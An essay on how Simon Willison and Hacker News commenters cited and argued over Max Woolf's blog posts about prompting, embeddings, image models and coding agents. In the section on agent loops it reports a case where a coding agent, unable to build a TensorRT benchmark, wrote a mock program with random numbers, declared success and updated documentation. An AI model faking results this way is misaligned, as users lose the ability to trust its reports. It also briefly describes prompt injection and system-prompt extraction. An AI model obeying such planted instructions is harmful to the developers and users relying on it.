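# How Simon Willison and other bloggers have cited and debated Max Woolf's writing on language models

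## Who Woolf and Willison are, and what Willison linked to from 2018 to mid-2023

Max Woolf is a data scientist in San Francisco. Since GPT-2, his blog has consisted largely of experiments with text and image generators. Simon Willison is a programmer who writes a widely read blog about software and, more recently, about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Willison has credited Woolf in at least 20 posts since December 2018. Other programmers have argued with Woolf, mostly on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and mostly about how useful LLMs are for writing code.

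In May 2025, when Woolf wrote about how he uses LLMs, he was a Senior Data Scientist at BuzzFeed and had worked on text generation for about a decade. He began with small networks that generate text one character at a time, then moved on to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and later to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also wrote gpt-2-simple and aitextgen, two free packages for generating text with GPT-2. In *Codex*, the part of his blog about OpenAI's coding tool, Woolf (2026) mentions that he spent five years as a software tester without access to the code he was testing. That background shows in his posts, in many of which he tries to find where something breaks.

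According to Heavybit's podcast interview *Ep. #39, Simon Willison*, Willison co-created the web framework Django, co-founded a startup that Eventbrite bought, and now works full-time on open-source tools built around Datasette, his program for exploring and publishing data. He also wrote `llm`, a command-line tool for sending requests to language models. He has blogged since 2002, now several times a day, and describes the blog as links to things he finds interesting, long articles and the occasional quotation. His newsletter, which he makes by pasting the blog into an email, had 20,000 subscribers at the time of the interview. Another blogger's *Letter of Recommendation* (2025) gives the links and quotations as a reason for anyone with even a slight interest in LLMs to follow him.

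### Models, prompts and agents

An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The user supplies a prompt, the text the model starts from. Woolf (2020) explained that the model predicts the next token, adds it to what came before, and repeats this with the longer text until it reaches a set length or produces a token that means stop. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely continuation. A high temperature suits jokes and stories, while a temperature of zero suits tasks where one answer is better than the others.

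Prompt engineering means wording the prompt so that the output meets specific requirements. Many services also accept a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. Woolf prefers to use models through their APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another, because he can then write the system prompt and set the temperature himself.

Programmers use LLMs in two forms that are easy to confuse. Inline code suggestions, as in the original GitHub Copilot, appear in the editor while a person types, and the person accepts or ignores each one. A coding agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools. It writes code, executes it, reads the errors and tries again, and the person may not look until it has finished. Woolf disliked inline suggestions because each one made him switch from writing code to reviewing it, a complaint that does not apply to an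 agent working on its own in another window.

### Twenty posts under one tag

Willison tags his posts, and one of the tags is Woolf's name. *20 posts tagged “max-woolf”* lists 15 link posts (short entries that point to a page and comment on it), three quotations and two longer articles. Half of the 20 are about how to prompt text generators, what they cost and where they fail. Four are about images, two are about having models write code, and two are about embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or picture so that similar items have similar numbers. The last two, on data science as a job and on the undocumented features of Hacker News, are unrelated to generative AI.

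The newest entry under Willison's tag for Woolf dates from 27 February 2026, when Willison (2026) recommended the post in which Woolf, until then a sceptic, changed his mind about coding agents. No later one has turned up. Willison's full index of tags still lists 20 entries for Woolf in a copy that dates from about September 2026 or after, since it includes an entry for GPT-6 Astra. Woolf published a post in May about the puzzling popularity of a Tencent model and another in July about usage quotas for coding agents, but neither is under the tag.

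Twenty posts is a moderate number. The same index lists 43 for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, 28 for the business professor Ethan Mollick and 15 for Jeremy Howard of fast.ai. Willison's page *2,046 posts tagged “llms”* lists about a hundred times as many entries on language models in general as he has for Woolf. By his monthly tallies, Willison posted 245 links and 137 quotations from January to August 2026, and one of the links was to Woolf.

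The figure is also a minimum, since it depends on Willison applying the tag. The latest post on a copy of the page from the first half of 2024, Willison's *12 items tagged “max-woolf”*, is from 23 February of that year. The current page has 13 posts up to the same date, so he must have tagged an older one later, and there may be others he hasn't tagged.

In all of these cases Willison is citing Woolf, and citations in the other direction are hard to find. Woolf doesn't mention Willison in his 2020 post on GPT-3 or his May 2025 post on his own habits. His three posts from February, May and July 2026 link often to documentation, Hacker News threads and other people's tweets, but never to Willison's blog. "Debate" would therefore be too strong a word for what appears on the two blogs. Their limited contact has been through comments and code. Willison learned of one feature of Google's Gemini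 from a comment Woolf left on Hacker News, and he later sent Woolf an addition to one of his packages.

### From data science to GPT-3

Willison first linked to Woolf in December 2018, sharing a post about what online courses leave out of data science. He called it really good and summarized it as saying that tuning a machine-learning model is a small part of the work, and that far more time goes into cleaning data, building dashboards, shipping models and thinking through the product and its ethics. The post doesn't discuss language models, but Woolf kept returning to the gap between a good model and a working product when he later wrote about them.

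Willison's first experiment with GPT-2 used Woolf's software, gpt-2-simple. In January 2020 he posted a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output, in which he had fine-tuned the model on *New York Times* headlines from different decades and used it to generate new ones. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of texts so that it picks up their style. Of the posts up to mid-2023, this is the only one in which Willison reports running Woolf's code and getting a result.

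Willison cited Woolf twice more in June 2020. He linked to Woolf's list of Hacker News's undocumented behaviours, and he posted a quotation beginning "Data Science is a lot like Harry Potter, except there's no magic", which he credited to "GPT-3, shepherded by Max Woolf". The quotation was probably one of the one-liners Woolf got by feeding his own tweets to GPT-3 and keeping the good results.

In July 2020 Woolf published "Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API", which focused on what the popular demonstrations of GPT-3 did not show. These demonstrations were spreading on Twitter and had caught the attention of venture capitalists. In one, by Sharif Shameem, the model wrote working web-page code. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Only people with an invitation could use it, and Woolf had one.

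He granted that the model was a large step forward, but said it was slow and that nobody outside OpenAI knew what it would cost. He argued that a startup built on it would have no defensible advantage, since every customer would be using the same model and a rival could work out the prompts. When he prompted it with tweets from @dril, an edgy Twitter account, it produced racist and sexist text that took him a long time to remove. He added that people posted only their best results. When he sorted his own generated tweets, he estimated that 30–40% were funny enough to use, up from 5–10% with GPT-2, but he called the resulting failure rate of 60–70% "patently unsuitable for a production application".

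If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get a usable result. That is 10 to 20 attempts for GPT-2 and 2.5 to 3.3 for GPT-3. Woolf reasoned similarly about React components, the building blocks of many web pages. If it takes three tries to get one that works, he suggested, a programmer might do better to write it by hand.

The weak part of Woolf's argument is the step from tweets to web components. The percentages reflect one person's judgment of which tweets were funny, and Woolf gave no sample size. He also distinguished creative uses, at high temperature, from functional ones such as mocking up web pages, at a temperature of zero. At zero the model returns nearly the same answer every time, so retrying the same prompt gains very little, and the average of three tries no longer means much. The failure rate also matters less when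 a person can discard two bad jokes to get one good one than when a product shows customers its first output. Woolf's conclusion seems right for the GPT-3 of 2020 if it is about unattended products, as the word "production" suggests. The percentages describe a model whose training text stopped in October 2019, before COVID-19, and it would be a mistake to apply them to later models.

Willison posted the link at 7:29 pm on 18 July with a single sentence calling it insightful. At 7:33, Willison (2020) posted the passage with the percentages again, as a separate quotation. The quotation leaves out the model's slowness, unknown price and offensive output, but it includes Woolf's view that the model was a massive improvement and still not good enough to sell.

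### Image models, prices and a one-digit answer

The tag page has nothing for 2021. Both posts from 2022 are about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download and modify. The first, from September, is about Woolf's use of textual inversion, a method that teaches an image model a new "word" for something from a handful of pictures without changing the rest of the model. Woolf used it on "Ugly Sonic", the design of Sonic the Hedgehog that a film studio showed in a trailer and redrew after an outcry. Willison's post gives only the figures for the training, which used five image crops and 6,000 steps, took about an hour and a half on a rented graphics processor, and cost about $0.21.

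Willison explained more in the November post and gave no figures. Stable Diffusion 2.0 had a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use. Users had learned to add the artist Greg Rutkowski's name to prompts to get good fantasy art, but this stopped working with the new encoder. Negative prompts, which list what the picture should leave out, worked very well. Willison's example was a cyberpunk forest in the style of Salvador Dalí, with "trees, green" as the negative prompt. Woolf's article covered the technique at length, including how to combine it with textual inversion.

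In 2020 Woolf called cost the most important unknown about GPT-3, and thought it might make most startups built on the model unworkable. He did not predict how OpenAI's ChatGPT API would resolve that question. In March 2023 Willison linked to Woolf's post on the API's price. It cost a tenth as much as Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and its output seemed at least as good. Willison found the economics "quite frankly weird". A business could now buy ten attempts for what one had cost, so it could accept even a high failure rate if a person or program could tell the good outputs from the bad.

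The startups were still in trouble, but now because the model was cheap. Woolf argued that a company could hardly justify starting with anything else, that it could plan to move to its own system later, and that OpenAI was counting on this. He did not envy firms whose main business was generating text. He had faced the same problem three years earlier, when he admitted that GPT-3 had left him with little motivation to continue his GPT-2 projects.

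Later that spring Woolf's tag appeared on one of Willison's longer articles, "ChatGPT should include inline tips". The article started from the journalist James Vincent's argument that OpenAI's warnings about false answers were not working.

Woolf usually publishes a test or a tool, often with numbers, and Willison links to it and adds a technical detail that he has just learned or thinks his readers will want. He does not report rerunning the tests, so a link from him is good evidence that an experienced programmer found the result interesting, but not that anyone else reproduced it.

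Willison's June 2023 post on simpleaichat, Woolf's Python package for working with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is almost all technical detail. He praised the design and noted that programmers could register functions for the model to call as tools, which coding agents also do. He had not previously seen the method that one of the package's built-in prompts used to force the model to answer with a single digit. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, and OpenAI's API let the caller raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Woolf's package used that setting to favour the numerals 0 to 9 and capped the reply at one token. This left out any preamble or explanation, so the calling program could use the answer directly.

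## Woolf's experiments with prompts, embeddings and images, December 2023 to November 2025

### Filling in forms

In December 2023 Woolf went from making ChatGPT answer with one digit to making it fill in several fields at once, using a feature OpenAI calls function calling. The programmer sends the model a schema, which lists the fields a function needs and the type of each, and the model replies with their values in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. In OpenAI's example, the function looks up the weather. The model turns a question about Boston into a location field containing "Boston, MA", the programmer's code fetches the temperature, and the model puts it into a sentence. Woolf mainly wanted the filled-in fields rather than the lookup, and he preferred the name "structured data".

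The model writes the fields in the order the schema gives them, so an early field can influence a later one. When Woolf asked GPT-3.5 for the distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles and then for the name of the answer's last digit, he got 382 and "two". With the fields swapped, he got "miles" and then 382. He used the same effect to get code and then an optimized version of it from one request, with a field for each. He gave no success rates for these demonstrations. GPT-3.5 multiplied 223 by −323 correctly when he supplied the numbers in a schema, but got it wrong when he also asked for the answer in a schema.

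Woolf also suggested that a schema might help against prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text a model will read so that the model follows them instead of the developer's. He reasoned that even an attacker trying to extract a secret system prompt would struggle to make ChatGPT ignore the schema. In *21st December 2023*, Willison (2023) wrote that he had been thinking of function calls as "one of the most concerning potential targets" for such attacks, but he granted that Woolf was right about some limited cases.

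They were probably picturing different programs. In Woolf's examples nothing happens once the form is complete, so the most an attacker can do is corrupt its contents. If the function sends an email or deletes a file, an attacker who controls the fields controls the action, even if the form is valid. The protection against leaks also depends on the field, because a system prompt can fit in a text field but not in one that accepts only a whole number.

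OpenAI did not enforce the schema at the time, as Woolf noted. When the company later released Structured Outputs, Willison pointed out in *OpenAI* that neither of OpenAI's two older methods had guaranteed valid JSON. Tools for openly available models could already guarantee it by restricting the model to tokens that fit the schema.

Woolf's post ends by thanking Willison for comments on a draft. Woolf rarely credits Willison, though in May 2025 he also linked to a Willison post about ChatGPT's system prompt.

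### Tips and threats

In one example from the December post, ChatGPT replied with the five emoji Woolf wanted when he offered it a $500 tip, but with only one when he didn't. Hacker News readers argued about this, and one objected that there was no way to quantify whether tipping worked. Woolf tried to quantify the effect in February 2024.

Woolf needed an instruction whose success he could measure, so he asked GPT-3.5 for stories of exactly 200 characters about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. Hitting an exact length is hard for a model because tokens differ in length. He generated 100 stories with no incentive and compared them with stories written under the promise of one of nine rewards, from a $500 tip to world peace, or the threat of one of nine penalties, from a $500 fine to death, written in capital letters. His main measure was the mean squared error, the average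 of (length − 200)². A story 50 characters too long adds 2,500 to the sum and one 100 too long adds 10,000, so a few very long stories can determine the ranking.

The results followed no obvious pattern by amount of money. Tips of $500 and $100,000 reduced the error, while a tip of $1,000 raised the average length. Among the fines, $1,000 did best. Woolf also tested whether each set of lengths could have come from the same distribution as the lengths of stories written without an incentive, and for most incentives he found no clear difference. With 18 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about one (18 × 0.05 = 0.9) should look significant by chance. Woolf recognized this and did not base a conclusion on the few that did.

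He then combined every reward with every penalty and generated 200 new stories with each of the six best pairs. The stories from all six were still closer to 200 characters on average, which is the best evidence in the post that the incentives had some effect. The most effective pair was a promise of true love for success and a threat of losing all friends for failure.

In the second test, which measured quality, GPT-4 wrote a news article for each of the 100 combinations. Woolf then had GPT-4 play an editor at *The New York Times* and judge each one. The score was the probability it gave to "Yes, this needs no edits". He found no pattern, and one of the best articles came from a prompt with neither a tip nor a threat. He called the results of the two tests inconclusive, but still believed there was some effect.

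Willison (2024), in *23rd February 2024*, quoted Woolf's "strong hunch" that tipping works and his plan to settle the debate with data. He didn't quote the result or add his own view.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test, found no detectable change in accuracy when prompts offered money for each correct answer, told the model to behave like a human participant, or did both. The study gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and copying strings of symbols. Each model tried each task 20 times, making 3,680 attempts with the neutral prompt alone. Accuracy on addition couldn't improve because every model always got it right, but average accuracy was only 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros in a grid. The study doesn't cover the quality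 of prose, and its models are much newer than GPT-3.5, but counting and exact copying are fairly close to what Woolf asked for in his 200-character stories.

Woolf became more confident about incentives without new evidence. In January 2025 he wrote that his research had left their effect unclear. By May, Woolf (2025) said in *AI Workflow* that financial incentives and requests for better output "do indeed have a quantifiable positive impact" on both obedience to the prompt and text quality. He supported the claim about incentives with a link to the inconclusive study. That claim goes further than his data, and the 2026 result counts against it for tips.

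### "Write better code"

The other half of the May claim is based on an experiment from January 2025. Woolf asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a Python program that takes a million random integers between 1 and 100,000 and finds the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. He then replied "write better code" four times. The first version was correct and took 657 milliseconds on his laptop.

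Woolf ran the experiment again with a system prompt in which he defined "fully optimized" and threatened a $100 fine. In every follow-up but the last, he told Claude that it had incurred the fine and should optimize further. In the last, he asked it to fix an error. The table gives speeds relative to the first plain version.

| Version | Plain requests | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1× | 59× |
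| Follow-up 1 | 2.7× | 9.1×, wrong digit sums |
| Follow-up 2 | 5.1×, after Woolf fixed errors | 65×, wrong digit sums, after a fix |
| Follow-up 3 | 4.1× | 100×, wrong digit sums, after a fix |
| Follow-up 4 | about 100×, with unneeded features | 95×, correct digit sums |

In the plain run, the early gains came from computing every possible digit sum once and from numpy, a library for fast arithmetic on whole arrays. The big jump came from numba, which compiles Python into machine code. Part of the gain must also have come from drawing the random numbers faster, since the first program also drew them inside the function. The numba version also had what Claude described as enterprise-level features, including performance logging and a formatted results table, though Woolf had wanted only a faster algorithm.

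With the detailed instructions, Claude used numba immediately, but the follow-up prompts led it to break the program. It replaced the digit sum with a faster calculation that adds up a number's base-16 digits instead of its decimal ones. The smallest number whose decimal digits add up to 30 is 3,999. In base 16 it is F9F, and those digits add up to 39, so the program would skip it. The 9.1×, 65× and 100× speedups therefore come from programs that gave the wrong answer. Only 59× and 95× are fair comparisons, and Claude needed Woolf's help to reach 95×. The Decoder, a news site about AI, also reported that detailed prompts gave Claude a head start but increased the risk of bugs.

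Woolf pointed out that Claude never used the statistics of the problem. A million draws from 100,000 possible values must contain at least 900,000 repeats. The probability that a given value is missing from the list is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 0.005%, so the list almost always includes both 3,999 and 99,930, the smallest and largest numbers that qualify. The answer is then 95,931, so a program that always printed that number would be wrong about once in 11,000 runs.

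A Hacker News commenter found a more legitimate shortcut, which was to add up a number's digits only if the number is smaller than the current smallest or larger than the current largest. Once the program has found both extremes, only about 4% of the list still needs its digits added. On the commenter's laptop, this cut the time from 55 milliseconds to between 7 and 10, without numba. Woolf concluded at the time that a person with an engineering background still had to judge which of the model's ideas were good. He published a sequel in September 2026.

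In *3rd January 2025*, Willison (2025) wrote that he used to find it completely surprising that telling a model to do better worked. His explanation is that a model keeps no memory between requests. The software resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so "write better code" is like giving the model some code and asking it for improvements, and it makes little difference that the model wrote the code itself.

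This removes the main puzzle, because the model needn't have held anything back the first time. It doesn't explain why the first answer was slow, or why later ones added logging and a results table. Woolf attributes the slow answer to models learning to produce the most likely text, which makes them drift towards average code unless the prompt asks for something else. The logging and the table probably appeared because "better" is vague. Willison saw something similar when he asked for a guacamole recipe and then repeatedly asked for a tastier one, which led to some bizarre variations.

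The explanation also slightly oversimplifies what the model receives. By the fourth follow-up, the conversation contains every earlier version and repeated demands for more, which may push the model towards more elaborate code. Woolf could have tested this by pasting only the latest version into a fresh conversation each time. If Willison is right, the results should be about the same.

### Searching 32,254 cards without a database

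In a February 2025 post, Woolf argued that small projects don't need a vector database, a program built to find similar items quickly that programmers often use to store embeddings. He used embeddings of all 32,254 cards in the game *Magic: The Gathering* to show why.

Each card is represented by a list of 768 numbers, and each number takes four bytes. The lists for all 32,254 cards take 99,084,288 bytes, or 94.49 MB (at 1,048,576 bytes per megabyte), which fits easily in a laptop's memory. To compare two cards, the program multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products. If every list is scaled to length 1, the sum is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more similar cards. A brute-force search does this for every card, which takes about 25 million multiplications. On Woolf's laptop, the search took 1.08 milliseconds on average, including picking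 out the top three.

Time and memory should grow roughly in proportion to the number of items, so a million cards would take about 33 milliseconds and 3 GB. Woolf thought the method would still be fine for hundreds of thousands of items, but that a business depending on fast searches should probably pay for a database.

He stored the embeddings in Parquet, a file format for tables, and read them with polars, a Python library. As text, they took up 631.5 MB. Python's pickle format was compact, but opening a pickle file can run malicious code. Parquet also keeps each card's name and rules next to its embedding, so a program can filter the cards before it searches. A search restricted to black sorceries, about 3% of the cards, took 1.48 milliseconds. This was slower than searching all the cards, because the program had to copy the filtered rows first.

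Willison called the piece fantastic and had Claude explain the search function to him, which is how he learned about a numpy function that separates out the highest scores without sorting the rest. His June 2024 post about Woolf's earlier experiment with embeddings of 1,000 Pokémon was mostly about the licence of the image model Woolf used. In the Hacker News thread *The best way to use text embeddings portably* (2025), a reader recommended DuckDB, a database that reads Parquet files directly and has built-in functions for comparing vectors.

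### Nano Banana

In November 2025 Woolf tested how closely Nano Banana, Google's image model, follows detailed prompts. He asked for three kittens in set positions, with specified clothes and eyes that matched the two colours of their fur. He specified one kitten's colours only by their numeric web codes. Woolf found that the image met every requirement. He also asked for a pancake shaped like a skull, then requested five changes at once. The model made all five, although readers pointed out that "left eye socket" could mean either side.

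Woolf attributed this to the part of the model that processes the prompt. The original Stable Diffusion accepted up to 77 tokens, a couple of sentences, while Nano Banana accepts 32,768 and builds on a language model that Google trained on code and structured text. Woolf gave it a JSON character description of about 2,600 tokens, and most of the details he checked appeared in the image.

The model failed other tests. It couldn't redraw his selfie in the style of Studio Ghibli's animated films, and it garbled the indentation when he asked for Python code in fridge magnets. Woolf mostly showed one image per prompt and judged it by eye, so the post shows what the model can do but not how often it succeeds. In 2020 he had at least estimated a success rate for his generated tweets. He published the prompts and notebooks, so readers could try the prompts themselves.

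The fridge magnets also seemed to reveal part of the system prompt, including a list of banned buzzwords and a garbled threat of a penalty for using them. Woolf took this as a sign that Google's engineers approve of threatening models, and wrote that threats tend to improve obedience. The magnet text shows only that someone at Google wrote a threat, not that the threat worked, since there was no version of the prompt without it to compare.

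Willison (2025), in *13th November 2025*, admitted that he "hadn't grasped" how Nano Banana differs from older image models. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole picture in steps. Nano Banana is autoregressive, meaning that it generates 1,290 tokens one after another, as a language model generates text, and then decodes them into an image. He also noted that it readily produced trademarked characters, and expected Google to restrict this.

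Woolf had written a Python package, gemimg, to run his tests. Willison likes tools he can run from the command line, so he had Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, add a command-line interface to gemimg. He then submitted the change to Woolf and showed it working with a picture of a raccoon holding a sign that read "I love trash". His tags for the post include "coding-agents" and "vibe-coding".

Google announced Nano Banana Pro one week after Woolf's post. In December, Woolf (2025) called it the best image generator, with caveats, in *Prompt Engineering*. It passed the Ghibli test, indented the code properly and rendered text with almost no typos. But it cost $0.134 per image, against $0.039 for the original Nano Banana, and took from 20 seconds to over a minute because it always reasons about the prompt before drawing.

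Woolf suspected that this reasoning step also made the images for strange requests closer to what most people would want. The original model had drawn a decent Ugly Sonic from 17 reference pictures, but Pro used the same pictures and drew something closer to the normal Sonic. Woolf wasn't sure how often he would choose Pro over the cheaper model, except for his blog's header images.

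## The May 2025 argument over whether Woolf should have tried coding agents

On 5 May 2025 Woolf published "As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often". Drafting a statement of his ethical views on generative AI, which he both criticized and worked with, had made him look at his own habits. Much of the post describes tasks where an LLM saved him time. The longest argument on Hacker News was about a few paragraphs near the end, where he explained why he didn't use coding agents.

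### What Woolf did with LLMs

BuzzFeed's site curators had drawn up a new set of categories and subcategories for thousands of articles. Nobody had labelled any articles yet, so Woolf would have had to label them by hand before training an ordinary classifier. Instead he put the full list into Claude's system prompt, sent each article's details as the user's message and set the temperature to zero. For another project, he had already sorted articles into hundreds of clusters. He gave Claude five articles from each and asked for a title and description that fitted all five. He also set Claude up to answer writers' grammar questions from BuzzFeed's style guide and cite the rules it used.

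Each prototype took an hour or two, including testing, but the category job alone would probably have taken days without an LLM. Refining the prototypes took longer than building them. Woolf was happy with the labels but gave no error rate. He told colleagues to have a person check any output that looked peculiar, but this check would miss wrong labels that looked reasonable.

Woolf didn't use LLMs to write his blog. Even with his posts as examples, they produced something closer to "Marvel movie dialogue", and he thought it would be dishonest to put his name on text that was mostly not his. He did ask Claude to write five comments on a draft in the role of a cynical Hacker News commenter. For this post, Claude's comments included the objection that the BuzzFeed examples were too simple, so Woolf explained why older methods would have been slower.

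Woolf had largely replaced Stack Overflow with Claude for coding help. He asked it for regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a script that arranged five images into one, and a tool that logged a model's training metrics to a database. He expected the logger to need work but liked several parts of its design, such as saving records in batches. He also asked Claude twice to make the code better, as in his January experiment. One reader of the chat log asked why Claude had made the database safe for simultaneous use and then also put locks around every operation.

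Claude was less useful for Woolf's main work, data analysis. He used polars for tables of data, but most programmers use pandas, an older library with far more published examples. Models often made up polars functions based on pandas ones, and he got tired of checking the documentation.

### Why he avoided coding tools

Besides distracting him, inline suggestions made Woolf no more productive overall and cost more than asking a model occasional questions.

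Woolf complained that agents in general were a rebranding of an idea that the ReAct paper had popularized in 2022, in which a model chooses when to use a tool. He agreed that newer models did this more reliably, and he welcomed MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. But he had found no use for agents that wasn't already possible with LangChain, an older toolkit for building them.

Woolf had little desire even to experiment with coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. He had heard of people accidentally spending hundreds of dollars without solving their problem. He thought vibe coding might get him 80% of the way, which was fine for a quick personal app, but that using it as an excuse to knowingly ship substandard code was unprofessional.

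Woolf had partly accepted his critics' main argument before they made it. He conceded that "on paper" a coding agent should fix the reliability problems he complained about, because it checks its own work and can take a whole project into account.

### What an agent catches

Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the hosting company Fly.io, made that argument in a Hacker News comment on 5 May. He was confused that experienced programmers still complained about models inventing functions. When a model in a coding agent invents one, he wrote, the program doesn't compile, the agent detects the error and the model tries again, usually without the user noticing. He also said that Woolf avoided agents because they were distracting, but Woolf had said that about inline suggestions.

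Suppose Woolf asks an agent for BuzzFeed's ten most-read articles, using a polars table called `df` with a column of view counts.

1. The model writes `df.sort_values("views", ascending=False).head(10)`. This works in pandas, but polars has no `sort_values`.
2. The agent runs the line, and Python stops with an error that names the missing method. The agent passes the error to the model.
3. The model switches to `sort`, which does exist in polars, but keeps `ascending=False`. Polars has no such option, so Python stops again.
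4. The model writes `df.sort("views", descending=True).head(10)`. This runs and returns ten articles, and the agent reports that it has finished.

The agent has dealt with what annoyed Woolf, and he hasn't had to open the documentation. But the list may still be wrong, because pandas puts articles with a missing view count at the bottom, while polars by default puts them at the top. If four articles have no recorded views, they take the first four places and push out four that belong on the list. The agent or Woolf might spot the gaps in the output, but Python raises no error, and a test on a small table with no missing values would pass.

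Even the invented function causes an error only if the agent runs the line that contains it. As other commenters pointed out, Python doesn't check that a method exists until it reaches the call. An invented function in code for a rare case could go unnoticed until that case came up.

On 6 May the commenter usrbinbash replied that code that won't compile is the "most benign case", and that the dangerous code compiles but has faults in its logic, security or speed, or omits something the user asked for. usrbinbash argued that having the AI write tests wouldn't help, because there is no reason to trust its tests more than its code. This slightly overstates the problem, since a fault gets through only if the tests miss it too. But the code and the tests can easily miss the same thing. For example, a model that doesn't know how polars sorts missing values probably won't test for them.

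Willison had already made arguments on his blog that fit both sides of this exchange. In March, Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that invented methods do little harm because they cause an error as soon as the code runs, and that the real risk is mistakes that don't cause one. He thought programmers had to try the code themselves, because even comprehensive automated tests can't prove that it does the right thing. He also assumed that people who complained about invented methods had spent very little time learning to use LLMs, which clearly isn't true of Woolf. He recommended choosing libraries that have been around for a while, which for Woolf would have meant going back to pandas.

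### When the loop goes wrong

The most worrying example in the thread came from stefan_, who asked Claude 3.7, running as an agent in Cursor, for a simple speed test using TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models. The first version used an outdated interface and failed to compile, and the agent fixed it, as Ptacek had described. The next build failed because the agent had overwritten settings that already worked. The agent then added more scripts and test files, which didn't help. Finally it wrote a mock program that used random numbers in place of the real measurements, ran it, declared success and updated the project's documentation.

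An agent can learn from an error message that something is wrong, but the absence of one doesn't show that the program does what the user wanted. Ptacek had already acknowledged that agents can "spin out". When that happened, he rejected the changes and revised his prompt, or wrote some of the code himself. This is reasonable, but the user has to pay enough attention to recognize a fake benchmark.

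Another commenter, darepublic, had already done the agent's part by hand, pasting code from OpenAI's models into an interpreter and pasting the errors back, and doubted that automating this loop would help. Past a certain point, the models' suggestions had stopped improving. In one case, a model kept inventing settings for an obscure piece of software after darepublic told it that the documentation contradicted them.

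One reply recommended starting a new conversation with a better prompt instead of repeatedly correcting the model. Another, from cma, asked whether it was better to spend three minutes with an agent or 40 minutes copying and pasting before discovering that the model was stuck. An agent could also look up definitions in the project's files, which might get it out of some loops. These are good reasons to automate the process, but they don't help much if the model can't solve the problem at all.

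### Whether he needed to try one

The commenter zoogeny objected that Woolf was "literally saying" he was an experienced LLM user with no experience of the latest tools, and thought people should try something before giving an opinion based on experience. When another reader suggested that Woolf was mostly worried about surprise bills, Woolf replied that he was less concerned about those than about "wasting money and not getting proportionate value out of it".

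zoogeny was right about coding agents. Woolf had worked with tool-using models, so he had grounds for calling agents in general unoriginal, but his doubts about coding agents came from other people's stories. The money at stake was also fairly small. A commenter who had recently started using agents, steveklabnik, spent about $10 an hour or a bit less. At that rate, a four-hour trial would have cost Woolf around $40, and he would have needed 30 hours to spend $300.

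Time was probably the larger obstacle. The commenter dml2135 had given up on agents after a few short attempts because they went in circles or mangled the code. dml2135 could imagine getting better results by adjusting prompts, writing rules files and trying different models, but had no time for that at a startup. Woolf might therefore have learned little from a disappointing afternoon about what agents could do for someone who knew how to use them.

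Some readers agreed with Woolf. Daniel Grady (2025), in *Using LLMs, generally*, began with a jab at anyone who would take a BuzzFeed employee seriously, then wrote "Yes, 100%" above Woolf's passage on agents. Woolf had hesitated to publish his post because he thought admitting he saw no use for agents could damage his career as an engineer. In the post, he conceded that something he read on Hacker News might completely change his mind. He changed it only after trying the agents of late 2025 and early 2026.

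Willison also commented, though he didn't tell Woolf to try a coding agent. He replied to Woolf's caution about less popular libraries by saying that his own experience had changed in the previous couple of months. He said OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had become surprisingly good at searching for details of recent libraries. He also pasted a library's documentation, or even all of its code, into the prompt, which he said worked well up to about 50,000 tokens. Both methods give the model the correct function names before it writes any code, so an agent should have fewer errors to fix. A model that starts a web search on its own is already an agent in the broad sense Woolf used.

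### Ptacek's longer case

On 2 June Ptacek published an essay, "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts". Willison (2025), in *2nd June 2025*, wrote that its frustrated tone perfectly captured how it can feel to argue that LLMs are useful. The passages he quoted address sceptics in general and don't mention Woolf, but they concern the same disagreement.

Ptacek argued that programmers are responsible for the code they add to a project, whether or not an LLM wrote it. Woolf agreed, and said he could stand by code only if he was fully confident in its implementation. Ptacek considered reading other people's code part of the job, and in the passage Willison quoted, he called it a "skills issue" if a programmer couldn't cope with an LLM's repetitive code. Woolf, however, had already tired of reviewing Copilot's suggestions. Whether an agent saves time depends largely on whether a programmer can check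 its code faster than they could write their own.

Ptacek also told readers that if they had tried and failed to code with an LLM six months earlier, they weren't doing what most serious users now did. *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, Ludicity's long and hostile reply, asks why enthusiasts had sounded exactly the same six months before. That's a fair question, although tools can improve even if earlier praise for them was premature. Ptacek reported a friend's impression that colleagues who didn't use AI were standing still. Ludicity's examples were less impressive. One programmer's AI tool fixed the biggest performance problem in an application but also made an "insane decision" about error handling. Another's agent spent five hours failing to repair some tests.

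All of these are anecdotes. In the May thread, foobarqux asked for recordings of people using the tools in real time, because so much depends on details that neither side thinks to mention. Recordings would have been more useful than another testimonial, and timing similar tasks with and without an agent would have been more useful than recordings.

### What Willison quoted

At 6:31 pm on 5 May, Willison posted a quotation from Woolf's article without comment. The quotation was about the finances of the AI industry and didn't mention coding agents.

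In that part of the post, Woolf strongly disagreed with the AI critic Ed Zitron. By Woolf's account, Zitron thinks the industry is doomed because LLMs have no real-world use, so companies like OpenAI can't earn enough to cover their enormous costs. Woolf replied that LLMs may solve important problems even if their providers never earn their investors a return.

This leaves much of the financial argument unanswered. A company can sell something useful and still lose money if it costs more to supply than customers will pay. The BuzzFeed projects are evidence against the claim that LLMs have no use, but they don't show whether Anthropic made a profit on Woolf's requests. A critic could concede that LLMs have some use and still expect the companies to fail.

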